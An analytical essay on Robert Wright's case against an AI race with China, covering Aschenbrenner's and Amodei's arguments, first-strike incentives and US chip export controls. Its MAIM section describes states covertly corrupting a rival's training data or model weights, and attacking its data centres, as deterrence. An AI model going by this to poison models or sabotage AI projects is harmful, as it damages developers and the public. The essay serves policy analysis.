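# Robert Wright's case against an AI cold war with China

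## What is the argument for an AI race with China, and how did Wright come to oppose it?

Robert Wright, an American journalist and author, has argued since 2023 that the United States should stop treating artificial intelligence as a race against China. He opposes the race framing, the view that the United States must develop the most powerful AI before China does and that policy should serve that aim. Two of its fullest statements come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Wright thinks a race makes catastrophe more likely and that only coordination between countries can keep AI safe.

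Wright came to the subject from evolution and history. *The Moral Animal* (1994) made him known as a writer on evolutionary psychology, and *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) used the same science to defend Buddhist ideas about suffering and distorted perception. *Nonzero* (2000), the most relevant of his books here, gave its name to the newsletter and podcast he now runs. Its thesis, as Lichtenberg put it in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (2026), is that non-zero-sum dynamics largely shape human history. A situation is non-zero-sum when both sides can gain or both can lose, unlike poker, where whatever one player wins the others lose. For example, two neighbouring countries facing the same epidemic each do better if they share what they know, and both suffer if they don't. Wright's other main idea is cognitive empathy, which Kuo, in *But China!*, a podcast interview with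 Wright, describes as modelling what is going on in another person's mind, as distinct from sharing the feeling. A diplomat uses it when she realises that a rival is arming out of fear.

### Aschenbrenner: a lead of months

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that based a national security programme on a forecast about computing. He measured progress in orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) of "effective compute". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) notes that this calculation multiplies growth in the computing power behind a model by gains from better algorithms. Aschenbrenner extended the trends to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, by about 2027. An unofficial *Summary of Situational Awareness* defines the threshold as the point where AI could completely automate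 remote jobs. Those jobs include AI research, and once AI systems can do it, they will help build better AI systems, which will do it faster still. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, about a year after AGI.

Aschenbrenner makes the military argument in his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). Superintelligent systems would also work on weapons, he argues, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example of what a technological lead does in war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.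 He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and a few months could be enough if AI accelerates its own development fast enough. In his view, nuclear weapons would not save the side that is behind. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could dominate every rival.

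Aschenbrenner did not expect American companies to keep such a lead by default. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he estimated were only two to three times worse for the money than the American equivalent. In a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It lacked the best algorithms but could steal them. He wrote that security at American laboratories was so poor that key discoveries would leak within 12 to 24 months. Worse, spies could copy a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, and China could start its own acceleration from there.

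He fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robotic forces would do neither, and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, and his argument doesn't assume that America has them. He wants a world that can still correct its mistakes.

Aschenbrenner also has an argument for readers who fear AI itself more than China. Controlling systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, and solving it may require a delay of six months or so at the most dangerous moment. A country could delay that long and stay ahead if it led by two years, but not if it led by two months. A treaty could in principle give every country the same time, but he calls that hope fanciful. Arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads,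 so a country that secretly built more gained little. If a few months' head start in AI brings dominance, a country could win it by cheating, and each side will expect the other to cheat. His case for a long lead and his case against a treaty therefore both rest on the premise that a few months can be decisive. Aschenbrenner does want a deal with China, but only once it is clear that America will win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for safety rules and limits on proliferation.

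Until then he wants secrecy, security and speed. He thinks the government should lock down the laboratories, the giant data centres should be in the United States, and the companies should work with the military and the intelligence agencies. He praises the chip controls, which the United States introduced in October 2022 to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He concedes that the race itself will be dangerous, with "tremendous" incentives to strike first before someone gains a permanent lead.

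As of late 2026, Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts look accurate. AI writes most of the code at major AI companies, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) Amodei expected something close to Aschenbrenner's AGI if the trends held for another year or two. China has not caught up through theft. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) estimated that American models were still at least several months ahead, and it attributes the narrowness of that lead to Chinese laboratories' talent, gaps in the chip controls and the large-scale copying of American models' abilities.

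### Amodei: a coalition of democracies

Amodei made a more political case for the race in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mainly about the good that AI could do. He conceded that he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace. It would also help propagandists and secret police. Free trade had not liberalised China, although American policymakers once believed it would. Democracies would therefore need the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, and he proposed an "entente strategy" to get it. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use its AI for military superiority, which he called the stick. The carrot was a share of AI's benefits for countries that backed the coalition, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries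 civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated and eventually agree to give up competing in return for the same benefits. At best this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year in which the Soviet Union fell and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

Amodei's offer would require more of Beijing than Aschenbrenner's deal. Aschenbrenner would guarantee noninterference, while Amodei hopes that AI will also loosen autocracies' control from within, by spreading information that censors cannot block and giving everyone access to an AI that can advise dissidents.

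In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came close, in some respects, to the best American models at lower cost, raising the question of whether the chip controls were working. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei answered that they mattered more than ever. He argued that AI smarter than almost all people would require millions of chips, and that the controls would determine whether China got them. If China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, and parity might not last, because China could put more of its talent and industry into military uses. Otherwise the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI helps to build better AI. He added that the aim was to deny China military dominance, and that everyone should have the medical and economic benefits of AI.

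By January 2026, Amodei's list of dangers had grown longer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still ranked the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, and compared selling it chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But he ranked democracies with advanced AI second and AI companies fourth, and admitted that including AI companies was awkward for the head of one. He said he was sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI, but thought biological weapons might be an exception because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

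In May Anthropic said it wanted an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It had doubts about the word "race", which suggests a finish line, because it sees the contest as continuing. It supported talks with Chinese experts on safety, but thought they would achieve the most when America is far ahead. A month later Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and again asked for tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies. Less naturally aligned countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, so China would first have to change how it governs.

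The larger change, in the second half of 2026, concerned speed. In 2024 Amodei had urged democracies to scale up quickly. In July 2026 he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September he argued in a new essay that the industry must slow itself. His position on chips has not changed. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the same essay asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chip-making equipment and to crack down on smuggling. By December, Betz reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026), Amodei supported a pause in frontier development, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Aschenbrenner had dismissed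 such an agreement as fanciful.

### Wright's opposition, 2023 to 2026

Wright's opposition predates these texts, which make a general case and are not replies to him. His interest in AI began in 1983, when, as a young reporter, he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, the pioneer of neural networks. By his own account, he was "not remotely close to getting the picture". Forty years later, while under contract for a book on cognitive empathy, he gave GPT-4 a layered scenario about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end. The model's one-word answer was "schadenfreude". Wright told Lichtenberg that he took this as proof that a machine could put itself in another person's place, and the book he went on to write was about AI.

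In June 2023, before the book, Wright published the essay *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (2023), which also appeared in slightly different form in The Washington Post. He argued that Washington was thinking too small. The ideas getting attention were domestic, such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's proposal that companies should need a federal licence to build the most powerful AIs. Wright wanted a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article in Foreign Affairs, which argued for "containing" the Soviet Union, but in the opposite direction. He thought the United States should halt its slide into a second cold war, engage with China, and draw it into an international effort to guide the technology.

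In the essay, Wright argued that AI's power to destabilise societies within a few years was reason enough to oppose a race with China, even for readers who doubted that AI might wipe out humanity. His argument therefore holds in more scenarios than Aschenbrenner's, which loses most of its force if superintelligence is far off or slow to translate into weapons.

In November 2024, a month after *Machines of Loving Grace* was published, Wright wrote another article, this one about AI companies and the military. In July 2025, Anthropic won a two-year, $200 million agreement with what is now the Department of War. Amodei cited the agreement that October as evidence that his company and the Trump administration both wanted an American lead in AI.

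*The God Test* followed in June 2026. Wright took the title partly from the Old Testament, where salvation tends to depend on people changing their ways. In Wright's version, humanity must overcome its tribal psychology well enough to act as a global community, and he sees fear of China as a leading example of that psychology. In an interview about the book, he told Lichtenberg that Amodei's picture of an existential race with China was a "suicidal ideology".

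Amodei is a China hawk, someone who sees China as a grave threat and favours pressure and superiority over accommodation. Wright considers him "sincere, more than most of these people", but thinks other companies use China as a talking point. When anyone proposes to regulate AI, they reply that China would pull ahead. Wright has shortened this reply to "But China!" and, Kuo reports, regards it as the talking point most likely to lead America astray.

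Wright suspects that money influences Anthropic, despite the company's sincerity. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human help, and it raised the idea of global coordination without offering a concrete plan. Wright asked why a company that had predicted this moment for years had not spent "like a hundred dollars" on finding out what coordination would take. He pointed to its upcoming IPO, at a valuation of nearly a trillion dollars, and suggested that its financial incentives discouraged coordination. Anthropic declined to comment to Lichtenberg.

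## Why does Wright think the race is unnecessary and dangerous?

Wright argues that even sincere China hawks assume without question that China would use the most powerful AI to impose its system on the world, and that they underestimate what a close race would tempt the losing side to do. He also thinks rushing would harm the United States even if the race ended peacefully.

### What China wants

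In November 2024 Wright discussed Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays with Nathan Labenz in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, an episode of Labenz's AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. He said that people in Washington and Silicon Valley commonly assume that China wants other countries to adopt its form of government, and that there is no good evidence for this. In his account, China will do business with anybody. It wants countries to join its economic zone and vote its way in international institutions, but it doesn't ask them to become authoritarian. Wright thinks Americans are projecting onto China their own country's habit of trying to remake others, through sanctions or, in Iraq, by invasion. He knew of apparent counterexamples, such as China's pressure on Hollywood studios over maps that show its territorial claims, but thought they had explanations other than a wish to make America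 authoritarian.

Scholars disagree about whether China is trying to spread autocracy. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019) that Beijing is not bent on doing so, although its conduct makes the world safer for autocrats. *A Global South with Chinese Characteristics* (2024), Niva Yau's report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined Chinese government files on 795 training programmes for foreign officials and concluded that China was directly promoting authoritarian government. Both can be right, because teaching willing officials is different from forcing a system on a country. But Yau's evidence counts against Wright's stronger statement that China isn't trying to turn anyone into a model of itself.

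In *Does America's "China Consensus" Make Sense?* (2025), Wright and Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, debated whether Americans exaggerate China's global ambitions and how its influence operations compare with America's. Influence operations fit Wright's argument less easily than training courses do, since the countries they reach didn't ask for them. But a government can meddle abroad to protect its own interests without wanting to export its system, which is roughly how Wright explains the Hollywood maps.

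In Nonzero in February 2026, Wright granted for the sake of argument that China's authoritarianism would make a Chinese victory distinctively worrying, but asked why an American victory wasn't worrying too. He imagined a neutral extraterrestrial who had watched Earth for the past half century, and asked which country it would expect to do more damage with a technology that gave that country control of the planet. Wright judged both by the United Nations Charter's ban on attacking other countries, and thought the answer was not obviously China. He listed American attacks on Grenada, Panama, Serbia and Iraq, followed by Trump's on Iran and Venezuela. China, he wrote, had not "launched a military assault on a sovereign nation" since it invaded Vietnam in 1979 and withdrew a month later.

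Wright's claim isn't quite true. In March 1988 Chinese warships killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash at Johnson South Reef, in the disputed Spratly Islands, and China has held the reef ever since. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border in the Galwan Valley, where 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Galwan is a weak counterexample because it was a brawl over an unmarked line and each government blames the other, but Johnson South Reef is a better one. Wright's claim holds if he limits it to invading or bombing another country's undisputed territory, and by that measure the contrast with the United States is still large.

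A more serious problem is that China was the weaker power throughout those decades. It may have held back because the American military could punish aggression, in which case its record is weak evidence of what it would do with a decisive strategic advantage. The comparison also leaves out Aschenbrenner's greatest fear, a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Still, Wright says that neither set of worries can be wholly dismissed, and his comparison supports that modest conclusion. It gives us reason to doubt that any country should have such power.

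The case for racing doesn't depend on the premise that Wright attacks, either. He acknowledged to Labenz that Aschenbrenner's scenario could hold without it. A government with no interest in converting anyone might still want dominance to feel safe, and its rivals would be subject to that dominance.

Aschenbrenner's argument does depend on China trying to build AGI. He wrote that Americans should assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". The commentator Richard Hanania replied that this assumption could be self-fulfilling. He argued that Chinese elites often adopt Western ideas, so if Washington treated AI as mainly a military matter, Beijing would probably do the same. He compared AI to biotechnology. Some Americans expected China to race ahead in genetic enhancement, but China sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison after he created a gene-edited baby. Hanania hoped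 that China might also fail to pursue AGI. DeepSeek's success has since made that look very unlikely, although it doesn't show whether American talk of a race influenced China.

### A reason to strike first

Wright thinks the race would be dangerous even if the hawks are right about China, because of how it might end. He argues that if the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, each believe that superintelligence will bring total dominance, the one slightly behind has a strong incentive to stop the other before it gets there, possibly by bombing. He takes the argument from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. Wright explained it to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein in *The God Test: AI as Cosmic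 Reckoning* (2026).

A simple inequality shows when a strike would make sense. Let p be the probability that the rival will win the race and dominate, as judged by the government that is behind. Let D be the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of striking, including any retaliation. If a strike would certainly work, the government does better to strike when

p × D > C.

With D = 100 and C = 30, a strike is tempting at any p above 0.3. If the strike had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 0.6. As the leader gets closer to superintelligence, p goes up, so the temptation to strike is greatest near the end.

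All three quantities are one government's estimates. Suppose the true value of p is 0.1, perhaps because superintelligence will take many years to change the military balance. A government that estimates it at 0.5 will still strike. Wright told Rozenshtein that he doesn't know whether a lead of a few months would bring dominance, and that for this argument "all that matters" is whether both countries believe it would. Hawks who publicise that idea may therefore add to the danger even if it is wrong.

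Some evidence suggests that in 2024 China's leaders did not expect a sudden AI takeoff. Labenz passed on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's inference that they probably didn't, because Taiwan's chip factories, on which American AI depends, were still standing. Wright replied that China's leaders were only beginning to digest the American essays. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the factories are still there, but a war over Taiwan would be so damaging that fear of war could explain this as easily as doubt about a takeoff.

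Labenz had just seen this argument played out in a four-hour war game he took part in at a conference in Berkeley. The game was set in 2027, with American AI slightly ahead of China's and improving fast. China saw that it was about to run out of options, and a war over Taiwan began. The players thought either side might win. The American president then gave the AI control of the military, it won decisively, and China accepted peace instead of using its nuclear weapons. A dice roll at the start had made the AI mostly benign, so the war was not caused by a hostile AI. A game can't establish how likely a war is, but people who think about AI for a living found this sequence believable.

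Aschenbrenner recognises the danger, and according to Dubach his remedy includes nuclear deterrence against strikes on American data centres. That would raise C. If bombing a data centre meant nuclear war, C could exceed D, and then no value of p would justify a strike. But the threat has to be believable, and it is hard to believe an American president would start a nuclear war because hackers had spoiled a training run.

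In 2024 Wright complained that Aschenbrenner's argument rested on fundamental assumptions that he had not addressed or even stated. This is unfair about the takeoff, which Aschenbrenner argued for at length, but fairer about what comes afterwards. Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to spend years making China hostile and then, once dominant, to persuade China that it is generous and trustworthy. Wright doubted that a country with a new president every four years could carry out anything so subtle. If China's leaders doubt it too, a promise of good treatment won't do much to lower D.

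### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that a country would have reason to attack a rival's AI, and they conclude that the threat of such attacks should deter countries from seeking dominance through AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return. Under MAIM, any country that seeks dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would be in danger along with everyone else if it lost control of its AI, and at its mercy if it succeeded. Hendrycks told Lawfare that superintelligence might, for example, design a missile defence good enough to end mutual assured destruction.

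The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would find out what a rival was building, and insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its training data or model weights so that the finished AI performed worse than its makers expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. If that failed, a country could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants of data centres. As a last resort it could fire missiles at the buildings, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. Defence is much harder. They estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring the cost of the project to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. For the same reason they oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence.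 Satellites would easily spot it, and China would act before it was finished.

Hendrycks and Wright both reject a dash for dominance, but they disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would prevent one safely. In the inequality, a low C makes the threat believable, but it also means that a rival will act on a smaller suspicion. With D = 100 and C = 5, the rival would strike at any p above 0.05. MAIM can keep the peace only if each country knows what its rivals would find intolerable and stops short of it.

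Wright doubts that countries know this. He debated Hendrycks on the day the paper came out, and argued afterwards, in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, that the nuclear comparison failed because the rules would be fuzzier and each side's actions more open to different interpretations. Unlike a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, a large new data centre could be for running chatbots or for a bid to dominate the world. Wright's own example was the chip controls, which Hendrycks and his two co-authors all support. He suspected that China found them far more threatening than American policymakers realised. MAIM would work only if such misjudgements were rare, and he thinks the United States has historically been very bad at cognitive empathy.

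Wright returned to the problem in June 2026, when he spoke with Labenz in *The God We Deserve*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution. He said Americans explain their policies on chips and Taiwan as defensive, while many Chinese believe the United States simply wants to keep China down. He compared this with the years before the First World War, when governments mistook each other's defensive preparations for offensive ones and responded with preparations of their own.

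Hendrycks and colleagues know that MAIM would need upkeep. They want governments to agree on the rungs of the escalation ladder, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets. These measures would help with some of Wright's worries, but he thought MAIM was unlikely to be stabilising even with some of them in place. One of MAIM's attractions is that, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it can work without long treaty negotiations as long as countries recognise the situation they are in. Agreeing on ladders and inspections would take a good deal of negotiating, which weakens that advantage.

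Secret sabotage also creates a risk that a country could mistake its own engineers' error for a rival's attack and retaliate. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which makes this confusion possible, though the authors count it as useful cover for an attacker.

### The cost of hurrying

Wright thinks an AI race can do harm long before it ends, because the "But China" argument blocks laws that might slow AI down. He told Rozenshtein that AI is about to disrupt jobs, friendships, family life and national security all at once, and that people will need time to adapt. When companies object that regulation would slow them down, he answers "that's a feature, not a bug". He also expects disorder to favour would-be autocrats, so the United States could become authoritarian itself while racing to protect itself from Chinese authoritarianism.

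Several technology leaders have used this argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. When Trump returned to office in 2025, Wang told him in a public message that "America Must Win the AI War". Weeks later, Wang published a paper on why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage. Labenz recalled that Sam Altman used to say companies shouldn't base decisions about AI on what China might do. By 2024, Altman was writing that the world had to choose between AI with Western values and AI with autocratic ones. Wright was not surprised, since a company that wants subsidies has good reason to frighten the government.

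In the Berkeley war game, Labenz played the AI companies' safety teams. The tests kept showing no problems, but he thought no test could justify continuing at that speed, and he demanded limits. The player in charge of OpenAI refused on the grounds that China would win.

Wright thinks Anthropic shows that even a company founded on safety can give way to this pressure. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes. Amodei insisted on explicit bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration said it would stop using Anthropic's technology and declare the company a "supply-chain risk". Many people saw Amodei as a hero. In Nonzero, Wright credited him with courage but thought his admirers had misunderstood him. Amodei believes that fully autonomous weapons have legitimate uses once they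 are reliable enough, and Anthropic had not objected when the military used Claude in its attack on Venezuela. Wright called Amodei's strategy towards China "completely bonkers", partly because it could get American data centres bombed.

In the same week, Anthropic gave up the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to release models above a certain level of ability until it had adequate safeguards. Its chief scientist told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is good evidence that racing erodes caution, but weaker evidence that the race with China does, since Anthropic's closest competitors are American and would go on racing even if China stopped. It supports Wright's argument indirectly, because a law could restrain all the American companies at once, and "But China" is the usual reason for not passing one.

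Hawks who worry about safety have a serious reply. Aschenbrenner argues that only a country with a long lead can risk pausing. Labenz put a similar defence of Anthropic to Wright in 2026, though he said he didn't much like the plan himself. According to this defence, making superhuman AI safe may be impossible without help from very powerful AI. There will then be a critical period, perhaps three to six months in 2028 or 2029, when people stop being the most intelligent beings around. Anthropic should get as far ahead as it can now, the argument goes, so that it can use up its lead by proceeding carefully during that period.

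Wright answered that the plan invites China to attack and depends on many assumptions about AI safety being right. If the handover is so delicate, he said, it would make more sense to slow down now and use the time to build international cooperation. His strongest point is the risk of attack. A leader that pauses just short of superintelligence gives its rival several more months to strike, and the rival may not be able to tell that the leader has paused. But slowing down early doesn't help if a less careful developer then catches up, which is what the lead is supposed to prevent.

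Rozenshtein objected that even the most extreme hawks would be glad to cooperate with China but don't believe it is possible. Wright agreed that turning the relationship around would be hard, but he thinks it is necessary for American security. On the Sinica podcast, he argued against the fatalistic view that arms races can't be stopped. Human rivals can talk to each other, he said, unlike cheetahs and gazelles, which are stuck in an arms race where each evolves to outrun the other.

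Amodei's later support for a global pause brings him closer to Wright on how fast AI should develop, but he still sees China as the reason the United States can't pause alone.

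## Do US chip controls on China do more harm than good?

Wright calls the chip controls the "chip war" and makes two main objections to them. He thinks they weaken one of China's reasons not to invade Taiwan and push China to build a chip industry beyond American control. He is right that the controls weaken that reason, but he can't show that they weaken it by much. The evidence on China's chip industry mostly favours Wright's opponents, although the controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from building very good AI.

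### How the controls have changed

The restrictions on chip-making machines came first. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales to China of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs more than $100 million. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would otherwise have received its first in 2019, according to the historian Chris Miller's article *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In October 2022 the Biden administration extended the controls to AI chips and more chip-making machines. Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar limits on their own machine exports.

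Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded by designing versions of its chips for China that stayed just within the rules. When Washington banned one of these, the H800, in October 2023, Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, changed its mind in July, and in August agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a far more powerful chip, though not Nvidia's newest ones. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that officials would review each application separately, and that a 25% tariff would apply when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

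Few of the chips arrived. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Beijing had begun to restrict imports itself, because it wants to depend less on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then, AsiaOne reports, stopped shipping them without explaining why. Trump and Xi Jinping had a warm meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it left the dispute over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

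### Taiwan's factories as a deterrent

Wright's Taiwan argument starts with one company, TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, mostly in Taiwan. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, put TSMC's share of advanced logic chips at over 92% around the time the controls began.

Wright also argues that a war would disable the factories. He told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that if the United States were losing, it would probably bomb them as it withdrew. If China captured them intact, ASML could stop supporting its machines, and production would cease. Taipei Times (2022) reported that Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, also expected a war to destroy the factories or leave them inoperable. Defense Priorities adds that China would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers and could not replace supplies from the United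 States and its allies.

Until 2022 both countries bought advanced chips from TSMC in Taiwan, so both stood to lose them in a war over the island, a situation Wright compares to mutual assured destruction. The controls then took away most of China's legal supply while the United States kept its own. In a war, China would now lose fewer advanced chips than before, and the United States would lose at least as many as before. If China also builds its own factories, it could come out of a war with a better supply of chips than America has. Wright imagines China's leaders reconsidering an invasion every year, as more American weapons reach Taiwan and make invading harder, and caring a little less each time about what happens to TSMC.

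After debating Hendrycks in 2025, Wright added a further step, which applies the argument about striking first to Taiwan. If China saw that the United States was close to AGI and well ahead, disabling the factories might become a goal in itself, because it would cut off the chips America needs to finish.

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps fit together. Suppose Beijing invades if it values taking Taiwan more than everything it would lose by invading.

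| Situation | Value to Beijing | Other costs | Lost chips | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries buy the chips | 110 | 100 | 20 | 120 | No invasion |
| Controls cut off most of China's supply | 110 | 100 | 5 | 105 | Invasion |
| Higher other costs, no controls | 110 | 300 | 20 | 320 | No invasion |
| Higher other costs, with controls | 110 | 300 | 5 | 305 | No invasion |
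| As above, but AGI looks near and stopping America is worth another 200 | 310 | 300 | 5 | 305 | Invasion |

If the other costs are 100, the controls lead to war, but if those costs are 300, the controls change nothing until AGI looks near. Cutting China's chip loss from 20 to 5 matters only if the value of invading falls in the 15-point band between the old total cost and the new one. Wright told Labenz that "you can't argue with the game theory", and it's true that having less to lose can't make China more reluctant to invade. But the game theory doesn't establish how wide the band is in reality or whether China is near it.

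There are good reasons to think the other deterrents to an invasion are strong. In response to Mowshowitz's point about the factories still standing, Wright said in part that an invasion would bring "a boatload of sanctions" on an economy already in trouble, and that China had many geopolitical reasons to hesitate. This is sensible, but it implies that chips are a small part of Beijing's decision.

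Defense Priorities reaches a similar result from the other direction, calling the chips a weak deterrent because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it thinks it is about to lose the chance of unification. In the table, that would mean a value far above 110 and a war that chips could not prevent. The think tank did not defend the logic of the controls, and like Wright it wanted Washington to ease tensions with Beijing. But it wrote before the AI boom made these chips so valuable, so it may have understated what China would lose in a war today if it could buy them freely.

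Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a reason to doubt economic deterrence in general. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, noted in 2026 that trade alone did not stop the invasion and that Russia redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption. It argued that China is different because it depends on Western-led supply chains that it can't easily replace, and that this dependence is the most reliable deterrent available. This argument gives Wright some support, because America can't threaten to withhold chips that it has already stopped selling.

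China still has a great deal to lose in Taiwan, though. The controls target AI chips and don't restrict most ordinary ones. Advanced logic chips of all kinds made up only 2% of the chip market when Defense Priorities wrote. Labenz pointed out that a single car can contain thousands of chips and that much of the world's supply comes from Taiwan. Wright answered that many of those are low-performance chips, but suddenly being unable to build cars would still hurt a country. China also kept some access to advanced chips. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024. The controls have therefore probably reduced China's stake in the factories by less than the example's drop from 20 to 5.

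The final step in Wright's argument, about AGI, is harder to dismiss, because China could gain enough from stopping America to outweigh even very heavy losses. China also wouldn't need to invade, since the machines are so delicate that missiles or sabotage could disable them, although Wright considers this less plausible than an invasion with several motives. But the controls are only part of the cause, because China would also have some reason to attack if it bought all the chips it wanted and still fell behind.

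New factories outside Taiwan should weaken this motive. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that TSMC is spending $250 billion on ten plants in the United States. Once American plants can supply most of what American AI companies need, China will gain much less by destroying the ones in Taiwan. But Goldstein thinks the new plants could also give the United States a large economic interest in TSMC, and so help drag it into a war over the island.

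In 2024 Wright complained that the foreign policy establishment was not discussing any of this. He had found only one person who had written about it, Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, whom he interviewed that October in *Is the Chip War against China Backfiring?* Lawfare has also raised the possibility that the controls are changing the protection Taiwan gets from its chips, its "silicon shield". Mowshowitz's point, made to Labenz rather than Wright, is the nearest thing to a reply. Hendrycks, who supports the controls, has debated Wright in person. The other defenders discussed below make general arguments that bear on Wright's claims but are not replies to them.

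### Do the controls help China build its own chips?

In their interview, Wright and Triolo also discussed how Biden had boosted China's chip industry. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to struggle with Chinese AI chips when they could buy better ones from Nvidia, with software their engineers already knew. By keeping Nvidia out, Washington gave Huawei customers whose money and complaints help it improve.

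DeepSeek became Wright's main example. The day after its R1 model set off a sharp fall in American technology shares, Wright (2025) wrote in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* that DeepSeek's success "highlights a fundamental flaw" in the policy. The company's engineers had found ways to get more out of limited hardware. For example, the H800 had slower links to other chips than the version Nvidia sold elsewhere, so they set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic. According to Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, it is reasonable to credit the chip ban for such efficiencies, since companies that can buy more chips have less need to be efficient.

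But DeepSeek trained on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made. Its success shows that good engineering can make up for weaker chips, not that the controls helped China make its own. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1 came out, DeepSeek had to restrict access for software developers, and AI Frontiers suggests that the company didn't have enough chips to meet demand. American companies can also copy efficient methods and run them on more chips.

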